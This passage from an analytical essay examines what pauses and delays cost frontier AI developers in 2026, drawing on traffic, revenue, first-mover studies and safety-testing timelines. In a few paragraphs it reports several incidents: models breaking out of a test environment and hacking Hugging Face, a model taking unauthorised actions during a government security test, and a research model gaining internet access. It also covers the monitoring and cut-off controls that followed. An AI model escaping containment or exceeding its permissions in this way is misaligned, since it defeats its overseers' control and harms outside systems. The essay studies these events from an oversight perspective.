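| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points of traffic share because of the ban, mostly to Z.ai's new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, but the figures support a milder reading. That loss is measured from the week of Fable 5's launch, when curiosity had pushed Anthropic's share up. Compared with the week before the launch, Anthropic lost 1.5 points, while DeepSeek lost 6.8, Google 3.2 and Tencent 3.0, although no government had ordered those three off the market. Total traffic also grew by a third over the month, so Anthropic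 was handling about 20% more traffic at the end of June than at the start.

The timing also supports this. Traffic to Z.ai's existing model was below its usual level in the three days after the ban and jumped only on 16 June, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Developers apparently moved because a good, cheap new model had appeared, and they would have tried it even without the ban, though some may have tried it more readily because the best alternative was missing. The data end before Fable 5 came back, so they can't show how many developers returned to it. OpenRouter's users are also not typical customers, because they buy little from OpenAI and a great deal from Chinese companies.

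Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, but has since rebounded, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The company's annualised revenue, which projects one month's sales over a year, rose 38% from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, which suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* rightly objects that two figures taken two months apart can't isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension, and that three days of access were too few for anyone to come to depend on the model.

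In the month after its return, Fable 5 brought in about 11% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. If it would have earned the same share of Anthropic's annualised revenue of around $55 billion during the ban, a rough calculation puts the direct loss from 19 days without it at no more than about $330 million, or 3% of the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, since some customers will have used Opus 4.8 instead.

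Anthropic's growth did slow sharply later, in the third quarter, after the ban. Revenue grew by 47% to $17 billion, and even in dollars the increase was smaller, at $5.4 billion compared with about $6.8 billion in the second quarter. Lost customers could explain some of this if they left gradually, but there are many other possible causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, and mentions a possible seasonal dip and customers' objections to how long Anthropic had to keep Fable 5 data. Nolan also found that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

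The data retention rules that resulted from the ban remained after it ended. Ramp's chief economist told Hammond that the Trump administration had imposed them and that they had slowed Fable 5's adoption. Price mattered more, however. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in July it brought in about three-quarters as much money from the businesses in Ramp's sample. Anthropic's Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model released in late July, passed Fable 5 in spending within weeks.

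Fortune warned in June that foreign customers might switch to products from their own countries. Ramp's figures don't show whether they did, because they cover American businesses. The ban didn't deter investors for long. FutureSearch, which forecasts company valuations, lowered its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value to about $627 billion because of the ban, then raised it to around $720 billion when the ban ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. In November, Anthropic raised a record $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

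### GPT-5.6 and its approved partners

The government also restricted OpenAI while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, according to MixRoute (2026), but only to a small group of partners that the government had approved first. Google, the one leading American developer that the government had left alone, had the clearest opportunity to benefit, but its Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its promised June launch. Anthropic released its new mid-range model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted its order, and put Fable 5 back on sale a day later.

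OpenAI's models reached the wider public in July, about two weeks after the preview, and the delay had no visible effect. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly in the same class as Fable 5, and that Anthropic had again extended the period in which subscribers could use Fable 5 without paying extra. Anthropic had attributed the original limit to a shortage of computing power, so the extension looks like a response to competition. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter up to late August, to more than $40 billion, after a slow start to the year.

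Ramp's data are less favorable to OpenAI, showing that the share of businesses paying it rose by only 0.23 percentage points in July, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 points. The two findings are compatible if OpenAI's existing customers spent more. Neither suggests that the two-week restriction drove customers away.

Both government interventions that summer affected the sale of finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training in the meantime, although Anthropic's foreign employees had lost access to its two best models. The companies' own pauses later that summer were closer to what the 2023 signatories had asked for.

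### OpenAI stops part of its training, twice

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI was also finding signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical under its own rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

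That was one of several stops of different lengths. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had blocked its research systems from running models that could execute code or reach the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time, starting with safety research. When OpenAI published its account, many Astra projects were still waiting for approval, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers experimented on a smaller scale. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring is permanent and uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

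Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's pause might put the two leading companies on different release schedules, because Anthropic had just said that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Nolan described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival.

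OpenAI's closest competitor stopped at roughly the same time and for roughly the same reason, so comparing the two companies can't show how much ground a developer loses by pausing. As far as their accounts show, the companies had not agreed to pause together, and no outside body verified that both had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of such ad hoc decisions.

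Astra, which became GPT-6 Astra, scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest of any model until November. This doesn't show that a leader loses nothing from a two-week pause, because when OpenAI paused, it already had early evidence of what Astra could do and had probably done most of the work that produced the score. Any loss would be more likely to appear in later models.

In a second, broader stop, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed without any live internet connection, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and a central system could now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

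OpenAI held first place on Epoch's index when this 11-day halt began. It lost the lead on 9 November, five weeks after restarting, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 174 and led by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and on 17 November Epoch reported that the two companies' newest models were roughly level.

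This does not establish whether the halt caused OpenAI to lose its lead. The lead had changed hands repeatedly in the year before, once after only 23 days, without any pause to explain it. Anthropic may have had a better model almost ready.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy the model) and the quality of its alignment. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no incident prompted the decision. Amodei wanted a higher standard than the company had met so far, and said the delay could be longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

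Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and related work to safety projects. This may slow Anthropic more than the later start. In simulations, six weeks without pretraining set a developer back only a few days, assuming research continues. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026) reports that smaller research and development projects are continuing, but they will have fewer people if the transfers last.

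Anthropic has delayed other things too, and some coverage confused them with the six-week delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei's essay treats the six-week delay and the postponed launches separately. Anthropic had postponed some launches because its classifiers, which detect attempts at misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. A postponed launch reduces sales much sooner than a postponed pretraining run does.

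The decision is in tension with what the company had told investors a month earlier. Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing as saying that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would adopt other pacing measures only if they applied across the industry. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to improve AI as the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Delaying one pretraining run while continuing the research is about the mildest slowdown that could follow from Amodei's essay without contradicting that plan.

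Anthropic was also in a strong position to pause. It had $146.6 billion in cash and other readily available funds at the end of September, before its share sale raised another $81 billion, and its newest model was level with the best in the world. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the company's training schedule, though its newly embedded evaluators may be able to see it.

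### Stops too short to measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index is too coarse to detect what most of these halts could have cost. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a company that lost every day of a halt and recovered none of them would see its next model fall short by roughly these amounts:

| Halt | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 0.4 points |
| 2 weeks (OpenAI, August) | 0.5 points |
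| 6 weeks (Anthropic, to January) | 1.6 points |
| 6 months (the 2023 proposal) | 7 points |

Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Even if OpenAI lost every day it stopped, its two pauses together would amount to about one point. Its tie with Anthropic in November is therefore what one would expect whether the pauses delayed it by their full length or not at all. Only a longer halt would produce a loss that stood out from the ordinary jumps between releases.

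The worst case is also unlikely, because these were all partial stops. OpenAI's researchers ran smaller experiments in August, and Anthropic's are running them now. A company that halted frontier training for six months might also keep running smaller experiments, and it would then lose less than seven points. It could lose more if the halt also covered research.

Customer loyalty is just as hard to extrapolate. Fable 5's 19-day absence did Anthropic little harm, but customers might not stay loyal for six months. On OpenRouter, developers switched when a rival released something attractive, and Z.ai's new model largely replaced its old one within days. A company that paused for half a year would face many such releases. However, Miles Clements, an investor in Anthropic quoted by Hammond, thinks that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier", and the popularity of the cheaper Opus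 5 supports his view. A developer that paused frontier training but kept improving its smaller models might keep most of its business customers for a good while.

The companies that paused voluntarily were also unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic were first and second in the world when they paused, with money to spare and, in the summer, embarrassing security failures to repair. Continuing might have hurt them more, through lost trust, than pausing did. A company in fifth place, short of money and with no scandal to address, would give up more by pausing, and no such company has tried it. Schmidt worried most in 2023 about Chinese developers' progress during an American halt, but there has been no long halt for them to exploit.

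Anthropic's current delay is the longest announced stop to a frontier pretraining run, and it has no outcome yet. The run is due to start in January at the earliest and will probably take weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-4 more than six months after training it. If Anthropic takes even half as long, customers will not be able to compare the new model with its rivals until around mid-2027.

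## Studies of what being first to market is worth

Until Anthropic's delayed model goes on sale, the best evidence on what a developer loses by releasing late comes from older industries and from how AI buyers have behaved so far. A delay causes a lasting loss only if customers leave while the developer has nothing new to offer and stay away once it does. These are unlikely to happen together, because customers who can switch easily can also return easily, and few leave when switching is hard. A lasting loss therefore requires some asymmetry, such as newcomers who pick a rival during the gap and then settle there.

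### Advantages of going early and going late

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reviews several reasons why the first seller in a market can keep its customers. A buyer who has tried the first brand knows that it works, while a newer brand is a risk. The first product may also become the standard by which people judge the others, and changing supplier may be costly. An early firm can also cut its costs through scale and experience, or sign long contracts for scarce supplies.

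In AI the scarce supply is computing power. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to computing and infrastructure. A developer with many users can also learn from their requests, and a successful one finds it easier to hire researchers and raise money. A company that pauses may be most vulnerable financially, because it must keep paying its suppliers. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which sells research to investors. Anthropic has enough cash to cover that, but a poorer company that lost revenue during a pause might have to ask investors for more money when its prospects looked worse.

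*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four advantages of entering late. A late entrant can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait until it is clearer which technology works and what customers want, enter when the technology shifts, and exploit the pioneer's slowness to adapt. Chinese developers that distil American models are free-riding in this way. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) adds that early entrants may acquire the wrong resources, because the best opportunities are still hard to see. Lieberman, whose work did much to start research on the subject, is now "arguably the field's loudest skeptic", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip*.

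### The pioneers that earlier studies missed

Most of the early evidence favoured pioneers. Studies using PIMS, a large database of businesses, put pioneers' average market share at about 29% and found that almost half of them led their markets. But the database covered only businesses that had survived. The businesses also classified themselves, and 52% said they had been "one of the pioneers".

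Golder and Tellis studied what people had written while each market was young, using 450 articles and 125 books. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a new product category, and counted it as a failure if its brand had disappeared from that category. They calculated results for 36 categories, including microwave ovens, chewing gum and copying machines. They chose 19 of these from lists of famous pioneers or long-standing market leaders, which should have made pioneers look more successful than they were.

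They also tracked early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or now leading the market | 11% | 53% |

Failed pioneers have a market share of zero, so leaving them out raises the pioneers' average from 10% to 19%. That accounts for about half the difference from the earlier estimates. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from successful latecomers who were mistaken for pioneers. For example, one earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, though Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

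This is good evidence that arriving first guarantees little, but it is less reassuring for a lab considering a pause. OpenAI resembles an early leader more than a pioneer, since other firms had demonstrated or sold chatbots before ChatGPT. Early leaders usually kept their position, and Golder and Tellis credit this to heavy spending on building the market. They also note that Gillette stayed ahead in razors by constantly replacing its own products, and a developer that halts new models stops doing this. But in categories that began after the Second World War, early leaders entered five years after the pioneer on average, and a six-month pause is short by comparison.

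The study measures market share, and a pioneer that later failed may still have made good profits while it had no competitors. It also doesn't separate the effect of arriving first from the effect of good management. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined which markets favor pioneers. It found that pioneers did worse where buyers cared most about quality, and failed more often where later entrants could use better technology. AI has both features, so its early leaders probably can't rely on their reputation for as long as a soap brand could.

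### Programmers who can switch by changing one line

Many businesses send requests to a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API), usually paying by the token. On OpenRouter, which passes such requests to many companies' models, a customer can switch models by editing a single string of text.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They excluded each version's first four weeks, when customers are still trying it out. The median frontier version then lost half its share of revenue in 12 weeks and three-quarters in 20, and a year later it had about 4% left. Versions lose share because customers find something they prefer, since a version never changes after release and its price rarely does.

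How fast a version loses share depends heavily on what customers use the model for. If a version's share falls at a rate d per week, it keeps e^(−26d) of that share after six months. The table applies this formula to the rates Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Use | Time to lose half its share | Share left after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 12% |
| Technology | 14 weeks | 28% |
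| Finance | 19 weeks | 38% |
| Law | 22 weeks | 45% |
| Role-play | 29 weeks | 54% |
| Translation | no measurable decline | about 100% |

Translation's place in the ranking is partly an artefact, because customers were still adopting new versions for much of the first year. Even so, the ranking makes sense, because a program that doesn't run is an obvious failure and programmers will go to the trouble of switching to get a somewhat better model.

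Some of a version's lost share goes to its own developer's next model, which a paused developer wouldn't have. In the main estimate, newer rival models accounted for about four-fifths of the loss. If only that part of the decline continued, a developer with no new model would keep roughly a quarter of its latest version's share after six months. Its sales would fall less than its share because the market would be growing. If the market grew as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues did in the period Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the developer's sales to these customers would fall by 50 to 60%. On OpenRouter, where revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, they would fall by less than a fifth.

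The four-fifths figure is less certain than the decline itself. Comparable rival models came out so often that Zhang and colleagues found few months without one, and shares fell almost as fast in those months. They therefore estimated who took the lost share by assuming that the appeal of versions at least 26 weeks old stayed constant. When they used versions at least a year old instead, the portion attributed to rivals fell to 53%.

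*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found customers more loyal. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, drew use away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no obvious effect on other companies' models. It also stayed more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (73% against 60%). However, Fradkin tracked each release for only a few weeks, and Google at first limited how much people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro. His findings don't rule out a slow drift towards rivals over several months.

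Customers who leave this easily can return just as readily. Half of new frontier versions became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. Fradkin found that programmers adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly even though Google had no earlier reputation for leading models. All four popular applications he examined used several companies' models at once, so an AI company returning after a pause would often need only to win a larger share of a customer's work.

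Zhang and colleagues, however, found that when a developer pulled ahead with a new model, its revenue gain did not measurably decline within a year, because later models in the same line sustained it. A rival that pulled ahead while another developer paused might therefore keep much of what it gained. To recover fully, the paused developer would probably need to release a better model than its rivals had, since matching them would give their customers little reason to switch.

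### Large companies

OpenRouter attracts people who want to be able to switch, and large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), which covers these buyers, reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had.

OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, so they may overstate Anthropic's share. But Ramp's payment records also show a shift from OpenAI to Anthropic. In April 2026, they showed Anthropic with more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

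Market shares could change a lot while few customers switched because spending grew so fast. OpenAI could lose share while keeping most of its customers if most of the new spending went to its rivals. Many firms also pay more than one supplier. In Ramp's data for July 2026, the shares of businesses paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about 83%, so some businesses were paying both unless that many were paying one or the other. Sacra describes companies moving work back and forth between the two as each releases a better model.

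OpenAI lost its lead among businesses even though it was first and took no long pause. That weakens the idea that an early lead is worth protecting whatever the sacrifice, but it also shows how quickly a company can lose ground when businesses prefer a rival's product.

Contracts give Anthropic little protection against losing customers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than it had just earned in one quarter. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

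PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written for investors, argues that the company's real protection from competitors is technical. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months, but says customers can't remove Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, just by swapping models, because they have built it into the systems they use to test and approve software. That is plausible for a bank with strict compliance rules but less convincing for software companies. The legal software firm Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

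Most of Anthropic's growth has come from customers it already had. In its stock market filing, the company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much as they had then. A developer that paused could keep nearly every business customer and still lose a great deal of future revenue if those customers gave new work to a competitor.

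### Cheaper open-weight models

A customer who leaves during a pause may also choose an open model, which no company has the exclusive right to sell. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs handled 23% of the tokens, although their total use was still rising.

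The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the second leaves out closed models from other companies. Both also measure tokens rather than revenue, which exaggerates the financial shift. If the other 77% of tokens all came from open-weight models and prices were still at their 2025 averages, the four American labs would collect about 70% of the revenue from 23% of the tokens. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), similarly found that closed models were still used for the more valuable tasks, while open ones were used for large volumes of lower-value work. OpenRouter earns fees on both kinds, so it has no obvious reason to favour either.

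The leading labs' hold on expensive work may be less secure now. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic so much money. Some customers have also built their own products on open models, as the coding company Cursor did when it based its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Such a customer controls its own costs and would be harder to win back than one that only changed supplier.

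Open-weight models also matter if all the closed developers stop together. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each closed developer then loses share at a rate of θ × s₀ × g, where θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability (they estimate 2.74), s₀ is the market share of open-weight models, and g is how fast those models improve. If s₀ were 30% and open-weight developers kept up the frontier's recent pace, about one unit a year on the study's scale, each closed developer would lose about a third of its share in six months. At half that pace, it would lose about a fifth. The slower case seems more likely, because open-weight developers would gradually run out of new closed models to learn from.

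### Consumer chatbots

People who use a chatbot directly have weaker reasons to switch and more to lose if they do. Their saved conversations and the personal details the chatbot has picked up from them don't move easily to another company's product. Many never choose a model, because the company changes the default for them. If a company released no new model, most of its users might notice only that their chatbot had stopped improving.

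Judging by user numbers, habit seems strong but not decisive. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025 to more than 1 billion by August 2026. Gemini grew faster over the same period, though from a smaller base, going from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, its Chrome browser and Android phones, which probably matters more to ordinary users than a few points on a benchmark.

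These are round numbers from the companies themselves. They don't measure how many people use both products or how many switched from one to the other, and there is no data like OpenRouter's for consumers. The slower decline in role-play on OpenRouter weakly suggests that casual users care less than programmers about having the latest model, but these users are also customers of a service designed for switching between models.

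### The cost of a six-month gap

The loss in API sales depends on how many customers behave like those on OpenRouter. If such customers bring in a third of a developer's API revenue, and the developer loses three-quarters of their business but keeps all its other customers, it would lose about 25% of its market share in six months. If they bring in two-thirds, it would lose about 50%. Nobody has measured the true fraction, but a developer that mainly sells coding tools would probably lose closer to 50%.

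Even a loss of 50% might not reduce revenue in dollars, because a market growing as fast as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026 would slightly more than double in six months. Anthropic's revenue kept growing that quarter even while, in Mowshowitz's view, its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. A spell of weaker models evidently costs a large supplier less revenue than the OpenRouter figures alone would suggest. But Anthropic kept releasing models that summer, and a company with nothing new for six months would probably do worse.

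A consumer chatbot would probably lose less. ChatGPT gained about 20 million weekly users a month between autumn 2025 and August 2026. If a six-month gap stopped that growth but drove nobody away, ChatGPT would have about 120 million fewer weekly users than otherwise, equal to 12% of its current total. This estimate could be too high, since people may join for reasons unrelated to new models, or too low if a rival launched something that everyone wanted to try. A smaller chatbot without OpenAI's fame or Google's reach could suffer more.

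API business would probably recover faster than consumer use. Programmers try new models within weeks, so a company that returned with a clearly better model could regain much of its API business within a few months. Somebody who started using Gemini during ChatGPT's pause would have months of conversations stored there and little reason to move. The loss of consumers could therefore be smaller than the loss of API business but last longer.

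All these figures are for six months without a new model on sale. A six-month pause in training could mean a much shorter wait for customers if the developer already had a finished model in testing and released it during the pause.

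## Records of release dates and testing time

Fortune (2023) reported that Robin Li said Baidu was launching its imperfect Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 "Because the market demands it". Li spoke through an interpreter, and the wording is slightly different in ITPro's *Baidu unveils 'Ernie' AI, but can it compete with Western AI rivals?*, where he said that Baidu's internal testing had shown the flaws and that huge demand made the launch necessary. In both versions, Li knew the product wasn't ready, and Baidu chose the date because of commercial pressure.

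Li claimed that Baidu was the first to launch a product close to ChatGPT, and that Google and Facebook had nothing at the same level. But Feng and Pan (2023) reported that Baidu released a beta version of Ernie Bot only to selected users and skipped the live demonstration. The beta release let Baidu claim an early date while exposing fewer people to the bot's faults.

Chief executives rarely explain a launch this openly. For most other releases, evidence that rivals influenced the date has to come from release calendars, leaks and the companies' own rules.

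### Launches on neighbouring days

Baidu's Ernie Bot appeared two days after Google unveiled AI tools for its email and office software, and Microsoft was expected to make a similar announcement the same day as Ernie Bot's release, according to Inquirer Technology's *China's answer to ChatGPT?*. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 two days before Ernie Bot. The releases may have fallen in the same week by chance rather than in reaction to one another, since Baidu had announced in early February that its chatbot was nearly complete. Baidu was probably in a hurry because of ChatGPT's success.

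Some launches will fall close together by chance. If four leading companies each made ten notable launches a year, on random working days, each launch would have about a 29% chance of falling within one working day of a rival's. That would happen to each company about three times a year, even if none of them reacted to the others. Real launches probably cluster more than this, because companies avoid the same holidays. People also remember launches that fell close together more readily than those that didn't.

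A company can't build a frontier model in response to last week's news, but it can shift the release of a finished one by a few days or weeks. The best evidence that it reacted to a rival is therefore a change in its release plan, or a rival's release date that was known in advance.

| Launches | Gap | Other evidence about the timing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then Google's developer conference, May 2024 | 1 day | Google had announced its date two months earlier |
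| DeepSeek's R1, then OpenAI's o3-mini, January 2025 | 11 days | OpenAI had given a rough date for o3-mini before R1 came out |
| Google's Gemini 3, then OpenAI's GPT-5.2, late 2025 | 23 days | Altman declared a "code red" in between |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Same day | Both models must have been finished already |

The evidence that a release was a reaction to a competitor is strongest for GPT-4o. OpenAI knew when Google's conference would begin, and the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch first.

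o3-mini is a warning against reading too much into dates. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and o3-mini followed within days. Anyone with only those facts would conclude that R1 had brought o3-mini forward. But Altman had said three days before R1 appeared that o3-mini would ship in about a couple of weeks, and it shipped exactly two weeks later. Rivalry may have moved other OpenAI releases that month, but there is no sign that it moved this one.

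GPT-5.2 falls between these cases. Altman's memo told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT after Google's success with Gemini 3, so OpenAI was clearly responding to a rival. However, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the alarm had helped with the model but wasn't the reason it came out that week. These accounts are compatible, because a company under pressure may work faster on everything without timing a release to spoil a competitor's launch.

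### From seven months to a few days

Testing is usually the last long step before release, so a company that wants to launch earlier may shorten it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described testing as less thorough, with fewer resources and less time devoted to reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the report's comparison with GPT-4, whose testers had six months, and quotes a current tester who said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

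In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Comparing the seven months for GPT-4 with the week for GPT-4o exaggerates the change, because the seven months include everything OpenAI did between training and release, such as further training and preparing the product, while the week covers one set of tests. The six months and the few days in the Financial Times report are more comparable, since both describe how long testers had, and they still imply a very large cut in testing time.

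By 2025 OpenAI was also releasing several models a year, some of them improved versions of models it had already tested, whereas GPT-4 had been its only major new model for a long time. Someone who tests ten related models for a week each spends ten weeks in total and knows the later ones better from the start. This could justify a shorter test for a minor update, but less so for a model that can do something its predecessors couldn't.

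### Whether fewer days means less testing

When the news site Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the site to the company's newly updated safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework divides testing into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests with thresholds fixed in advance, and every covered model must undergo them before release. "Deep dives" include attempts by human experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies and assessments by independent groups. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, can ask for a deep dive if it is unsure after seeing the automated results. If a model stays below the thresholds, the group may approve it without a deep dive.

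Automated testing can shrink from months to days. If a company wants to run 1,000 tasks that each take a model ten hours, one copy of the model would need more than a year to do them in sequence, but 1,000 copies can finish in ten hours. A company with plenty of chips could run more of these tests in a week in 2025 than it managed in six months in 2022.

Exploratory testing by people is harder to shorten. In one week, 130 experts could put in as many hours as five experts do in 26 weeks, but they couldn't build on each other's discoveries in the same way. Testers often find a weakness, think about what caused it and then try a related attack. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A test lasting a few days would probably have missed them unless someone already knew what to look for.

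OpenAI also told the newspaper that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. Some critics had complained that the company tested earlier versions of a model, known as checkpoints, instead of the one it released. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were essentially identical to the final product. Testing checkpoints is a sensible way to save time, because a team can finish much of its work before the final version exists. But relying on those tests is only safe if later training changes the model little, and the final version still needs enough testing to confirm that.

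Companies can also keep checking models after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, provides for monitoring after launch and occasional lighter evaluations when a model's risks may have changed. These checks catch problems that no short test would, but only after the public has the model.

Fewer days of testing need not mean fewer tests, but they probably mean less of the open-ended human work that finds unfamiliar dangers. OpenAI's own framework treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people will later get out of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by staff had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. That is a reason to want more time with a new kind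 of model, however fast the automated tests run.

### What insiders can know

Testers know their own deadlines, so eight people saying their time had shrunk is good evidence that it had. They are less reliable on how much testing the company did overall. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures inside OpenAI were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. A tester given three days might not know about automated tests that had been running for weeks. Unhappy testers are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

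A dispute in August 2026 shows how a leak can be right about the facts and still mislead. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI denied it and said it still had leaders for each area of risk, who all reported to its head of safety. Both sides agreed that separate people now handled biological risks and hacking, but they disagreed about whether this arrangement still counted as a team. The Financial Times emphasised that the change came weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but the timing doesn't show whether the break-in led to the change.

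Motive is the hardest thing to establish from leaks, because the people who test a model seldom choose its launch date. They may hear that management wants to beat Google, as staff reportedly did with GPT-4o, but they can't easily tell whether the model would have launched later without Google. An executive's own admission, such as Li's remark, is better evidence. Anthropic made a similar admission in 2026 when it told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for weakening a safety promise, according to Firstpost. Companies normally have little to gain from such admissions, though blaming competitors can also be a convenient excuse.

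### Outside evaluators and their access

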